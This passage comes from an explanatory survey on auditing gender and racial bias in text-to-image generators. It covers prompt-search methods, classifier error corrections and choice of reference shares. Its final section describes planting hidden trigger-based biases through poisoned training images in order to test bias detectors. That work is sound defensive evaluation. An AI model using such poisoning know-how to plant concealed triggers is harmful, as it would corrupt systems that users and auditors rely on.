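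The search was less successful for other groups. With the prompts it chose to favour women, the fine-tuned model drew 42% women, fewer than the 51% it drew for the standard prompts. For race, the search found little in either treated model. In the fine-tuned one, it produced 40% White people, compared with 48% for the language model alone. On FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the simple instruction worked better than the search for both men and women, although the search on those models used only one half-denoised image per candidate to save computation.

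BGPS can raise the share of men just by choosing a job such as mechanic, so the researchers also tested it with the job held constant. In the original model, the share of women among doctors rose from 33% with ordinary descriptions to 78% with ones BGPS found. The words around a job title can therefore reverse its usual skew. But some of the published descriptions are not neutral, such as one of a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being".

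### Searching for missing concepts

BGPS needs a classifier for each attribute, so it searches only for biases the auditor has chosen. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, December 2025) removed this restriction. Its method starts with 15 short prompts from a language model and scores each for bias. It then keeps the five most biased, has the language model write two altered versions of each, adds five new prompts and repeats.

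To score a prompt, the language model writes 15 more specific versions of it, such as "a female scientist" for "a scientist". The generator makes 15 images from the original prompt, and CLIP measures how similar every image is to every version. If no image resembles "a female scientist", the images lack that concept. The score is

½ · [Q(best match for each version) + Q(best match for each image)] / average similarity

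Q takes the fourth-lowest of the 15 values, so a few poor matches do not affect the result. The first term falls when the images miss a concept, and the second falls when they contain something that none of the versions describes. A lower score means more bias.

The score detects missing concepts better than unequal shares, as a simplified example with two versions, "a male scientist" and "a female scientist", shows. Suppose a matching image has a similarity of 0.30 and a non-matching one 0.22, and Q takes the lowest value. If all 15 images show men, the best match for the female version is only 0.22, and the score is ½ · (0.22 + 0.30) / 0.26 = 1.00. If the images are split almost evenly between men and women, both terms are 0.30 and the score is 1.15. A set of 14 men and one woman also scores 1.15, because one woman is enough to match the female version.

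The method found that FLUX.1 Schnell generated only men for a prompt about a scientist and always showed a playing dog on grass. Across four generators, the missing concepts most often concerned the setting, which means much of what the method finds is harmless repetition. Participants in a user study mostly agreed with the ranking. A majority judged the images from a mined prompt to be less biased than those from a random one in only 4 of 40 comparisons.

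Cohen and colleagues use a caption about a person holding a hot dog with onions to illustrate how their method differs from *OpenBias*. *OpenBias* proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, which made no sense because the pictures showed no visible person. The concepts it missed included other locations and a child.

### Searched prompts and ordinary use

A search selects the prompts with the largest skews, so its results don't measure how often users encounter such prompts. In BGPS, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. If one in 1,000 prompts about scientists contained that phrase, the overall share of men would rise by only 0.03 percentage points. The prompts found by the search are also less natural than the standard ones. A language model rated their plausibility at 2.6, compared with 3.8 for the standard prompts.

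The figures for single prompts are also uncertain, because each comes from at most ten images. A "medical professional" in a lab coat was a man in 67% of the images when holding a stethoscope and in 30% when holding a clipboard. That difference is only three or four images, so it could reflect a real association or chance. The averages over 100 prompts are much more reliable.

A prompt's rarity matters less when testing a claim that a model no longer has a bias. If a developer reports that a treated model has lost its association between men and technical work, a readable prompt that reliably brings it back is a counterexample, even if few people would type it. Such prompts can also help reduce the bias. When the researchers trained the fine-tuned model further on prompts found by the search, a new search reached only 47% men, compared with 71% after the same amount of extra training on standard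 prompts.

To estimate the effect on users, an auditor could search a collection of real prompts for the suspicious phrases, then generate images from a random sample of the matching prompts with and without the phrase. Chinchure and colleagues took some of their test prompts from one such collection, DiffusionDB, which contains 2.3 million prompts. Small changes in wording would need the same check, since *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* found markedly different gender shares for near-synonyms such as "a person" and "one person".

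### Perceived gender and race

After generating the images, auditors have to label the people in them. A person in a photograph could state their gender and ethnic identity and correct an observer's wrong guess, but a generated person has no such identity, so the label records only appearance. Appearance labels are enough to measure what viewers see, but they exclude anyone whose identity has no standard appearance. For example, a classifier with only the labels "male" and "female" will put every androgynous or non-binary-looking person into one of the two.

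The seven racial groups in the LAION-400M labels have no category for Indigenous people or people of mixed heritage. The evaluation of BGPS used only four groups and merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one. If a generator stopped drawing Middle Eastern people and drew White people instead, its result in this evaluation would stay the same.

To validate their LAION-400M labels, Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

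κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For race or ethnicity, kappa was 0.638 between people and the classifier and 0.654 between the two people. If two annotators used eight labels (the seven groups and "unclear") equally often, they would agree on 12.5% of the images by chance. A kappa of 0.654 would then mean that they disagreed on about 30% of the images.

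The disputed cases have no agreed answer, so the similar kappas don't show that the classifier is accurate, and a better classifier couldn't settle those cases. The disagreements were mostly over whether people were White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and whether they were East or Southeast Asian. A small difference between two generators in the share of Latino people may therefore reflect how the classifier separates these groups. The study had only two annotators, so it also can't show whether people elsewhere would separate them differently.

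Gender caused fewer problems, as the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women. But when a person was mostly hidden, the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing. In an audit of generated images, such a classifier could label someone a man or a woman because of a stereotyped outfit.

### Errors that favour one group

A classifier can distort the shares even when its overall accuracy is high. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* gives the relation for two groups. If p is the true share of women, and the classifier recognises a fraction a_w of the women and a_m of the men, the measured share is

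p_measured = p · a_w + (1 − p) · (1 − a_m)

The first term counts the women it labels correctly and the second the men it mistakes for women. Suppose it recognises 80% of women but 98% of men:

| True share of women | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 72.2% |

At 10% women, the two kinds of error happen to cancel. At 50%, a balanced generator appears to favour men. A developer who raised the share of women from 10% to 50% would see only about three quarters of the improvement. An auditor who knows both recognition rates can solve the equation for p:

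p = (p_measured + a_m − 1) / (a_w + a_m − 1)

For the second row, this gives (0.41 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.50.

The researchers measured these errors by having people label generated faces. With a gender classifier that was about 97% accurate, the measured share was off by 5% of its true value. When CLIP classified Stable Diffusion images, the error was up to 9%. Their correction reduced these errors to 0.6% and 0.05%, respectively. Some published improvements in fairness had been smaller than the uncorrected error. The correction requires the classifier's recognition rates to hold for the images being tested, and rates measured on modern portraits may not apply to engravings or crowded scenes.

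TIBET tested the effect of labelling errors differently, by simulating them. With 18% of the answers wrong, its bias score changed by only 13%. But the simulation distributed the errors at random, and errors that mostly affect one group don't average out.

### Judges related to the generator

CLIP is the text encoder in many image generators and is also often used to score their images. If CLIP represents two concepts in nearly the same way, the generator may not show the difference between them, and the scores may not reveal the error. *Bias Begets Bias* found a related problem, in which CLIP gave higher scores to pictures that matched its own stereotypes. CLIP scores can also be unreliable for other reasons. When TIBET compared images by CLIP similarity instead of by questions and answers, the correlation between its ranking of biases and human ratings fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

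Cohen and colleagues reduce the risk by comparing images with explicit alternatives, such as "a female doctor", instead of the plain prompt. They chose CLIP over two similar models because its ranking of occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 correlated best with the gender and racial majorities in US labour statistics (0.72, against 0.63 and 0.62). However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP. The comparison also assumes that the generator's skews match those of the workforce. If a generator drew equal shares for every job, even a perfectly accurate score would not correlate with the labour statistics.

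The evaluation of BGPS has a similar weakness, since the same work produced both the fine-tuned model and the classifiers used to evaluate it. An auditor can check for shared errors by having people label a sample of images from each generator being compared, or by using a second classifier trained on different data.

### One occupation, three references

The same count can support different conclusions depending on the reference. In the earlier engineer example, the share of women was 10% in the output and 25% in the training data. Suppose that it is 15% in the relevant workforce:

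| Reference | Share of women | Output minus reference | Fairness discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −40 points | 0.57 |
| All training captions for engineers | 25% | −15 points | 0.21 |
| Workforce (assumed figure) | 15% | −5 points | 0.07 |

If the generator drew 20% women instead, it would under-represent them relative to the training data and over-represent them relative to the workforce. Both findings would be correct, because the comparisons test different things. Comparing the pictures with equal shares tests whether the generator treats the two groups alike. Comparing them with labour statistics, which vary by country and year, tests whether the generator reflects who does the job now, including the effects of past discrimination. Comparing them with the training data helps to establish what the model added, but reproducing a skewed dataset perfectly wouldn't make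 the pictures fair.

An audit also needs a limit on how large a gap is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that most studies that choose a target measure the distance from it but set no limit. One study that did set a limit found that only 8 of 43 occupations were within five percentage points of the US workforce. Checking such a limit requires enough images, because with 100 images and a share near 50%, chance alone produces a margin of error of about ten points. Reducing it to five points takes about 400 images.

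### Gaps that cancel

Averages across prompts can conceal large skews. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 53% men for the standard job prompts because jobs that mostly produced men offset jobs that mostly produced women. A signed score has the same problem when a correction reverses a stereotype, as in POSE's case of the janitors. Suppose an audit measures how much more often men than women are shown working:

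| | Janitor | Engineer | Signed average | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | +30 points | +30 points | +30 | 30 |
| After the correction | −30 points | +30 points | 0 | 30 |

The average size of the gaps shows that they remain, but it would also stay at 30 if both gaps reversed direction. An auditor therefore needs the sign and size of the gap for every job, and enough images to tell a reversal from noise.

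### Testing an audit on a known bias

One way to test an audit is to plant a bias in a model and see whether the audit finds it. This is more direct than checking the audit's results against labour statistics or human impressions. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, compared four generators with versions they had deliberately biased.

*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) planted biases in 17 models. In one, prompts that combined "president" and "writing" produced a bald man with a red tie. Each model's training set had 400 images with the planted feature, which their captions didn't mention. It also had 800 ordinary images for the individual trigger words, so that only the combination would activate the bias. A vision-language model then looked for attributes that appeared unusually often and found the planted ones with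 91.6% accuracy. According to earlier work cited in the paper, *OpenBias* struggled to detect biases of this kind.

The test was easier than a real audit. The detector received images from prompts that already contained the suspected trigger, and people had removed ambiguous images from the test set. Its settings also suit planted biases better than social ones. It reports an attribute only if

(share of images with the attribute) − (expected share) > 0.6

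If men are expected to make up 50% of doctors, even a generator that draws every doctor as a man scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and passes.

Both tests evaluated methods that examine the generated images. A planted bias could also test methods that examine the model's internals, because the researcher can choose which part of the model learns it. One copy of a generator could learn to associate an unfamiliar job title with women through changes to the text encoder alone, and another through changes to the denoising network alone. A third copy would receive the same amount of training with equal numbers of men and women. An auditor who doesn't know which copy is which would apply probes, sparse features or patching. A reliable method should identify the altered part in the first two copies and report no gender association for the title in the third. Repeating the test with weaker associations, such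 as 60% women instead of 90%, would show how small a skew the method can detect.

A method that passes the test might still miss ordinary stereotypes. Brief fine-tuning may store an association in a few places, while one learned from millions of captions may be spread across many words and layers. Failing the test would be more informative, because if a method can't locate a strong bias in a known place, there is little reason to trust its account of an unknown one.
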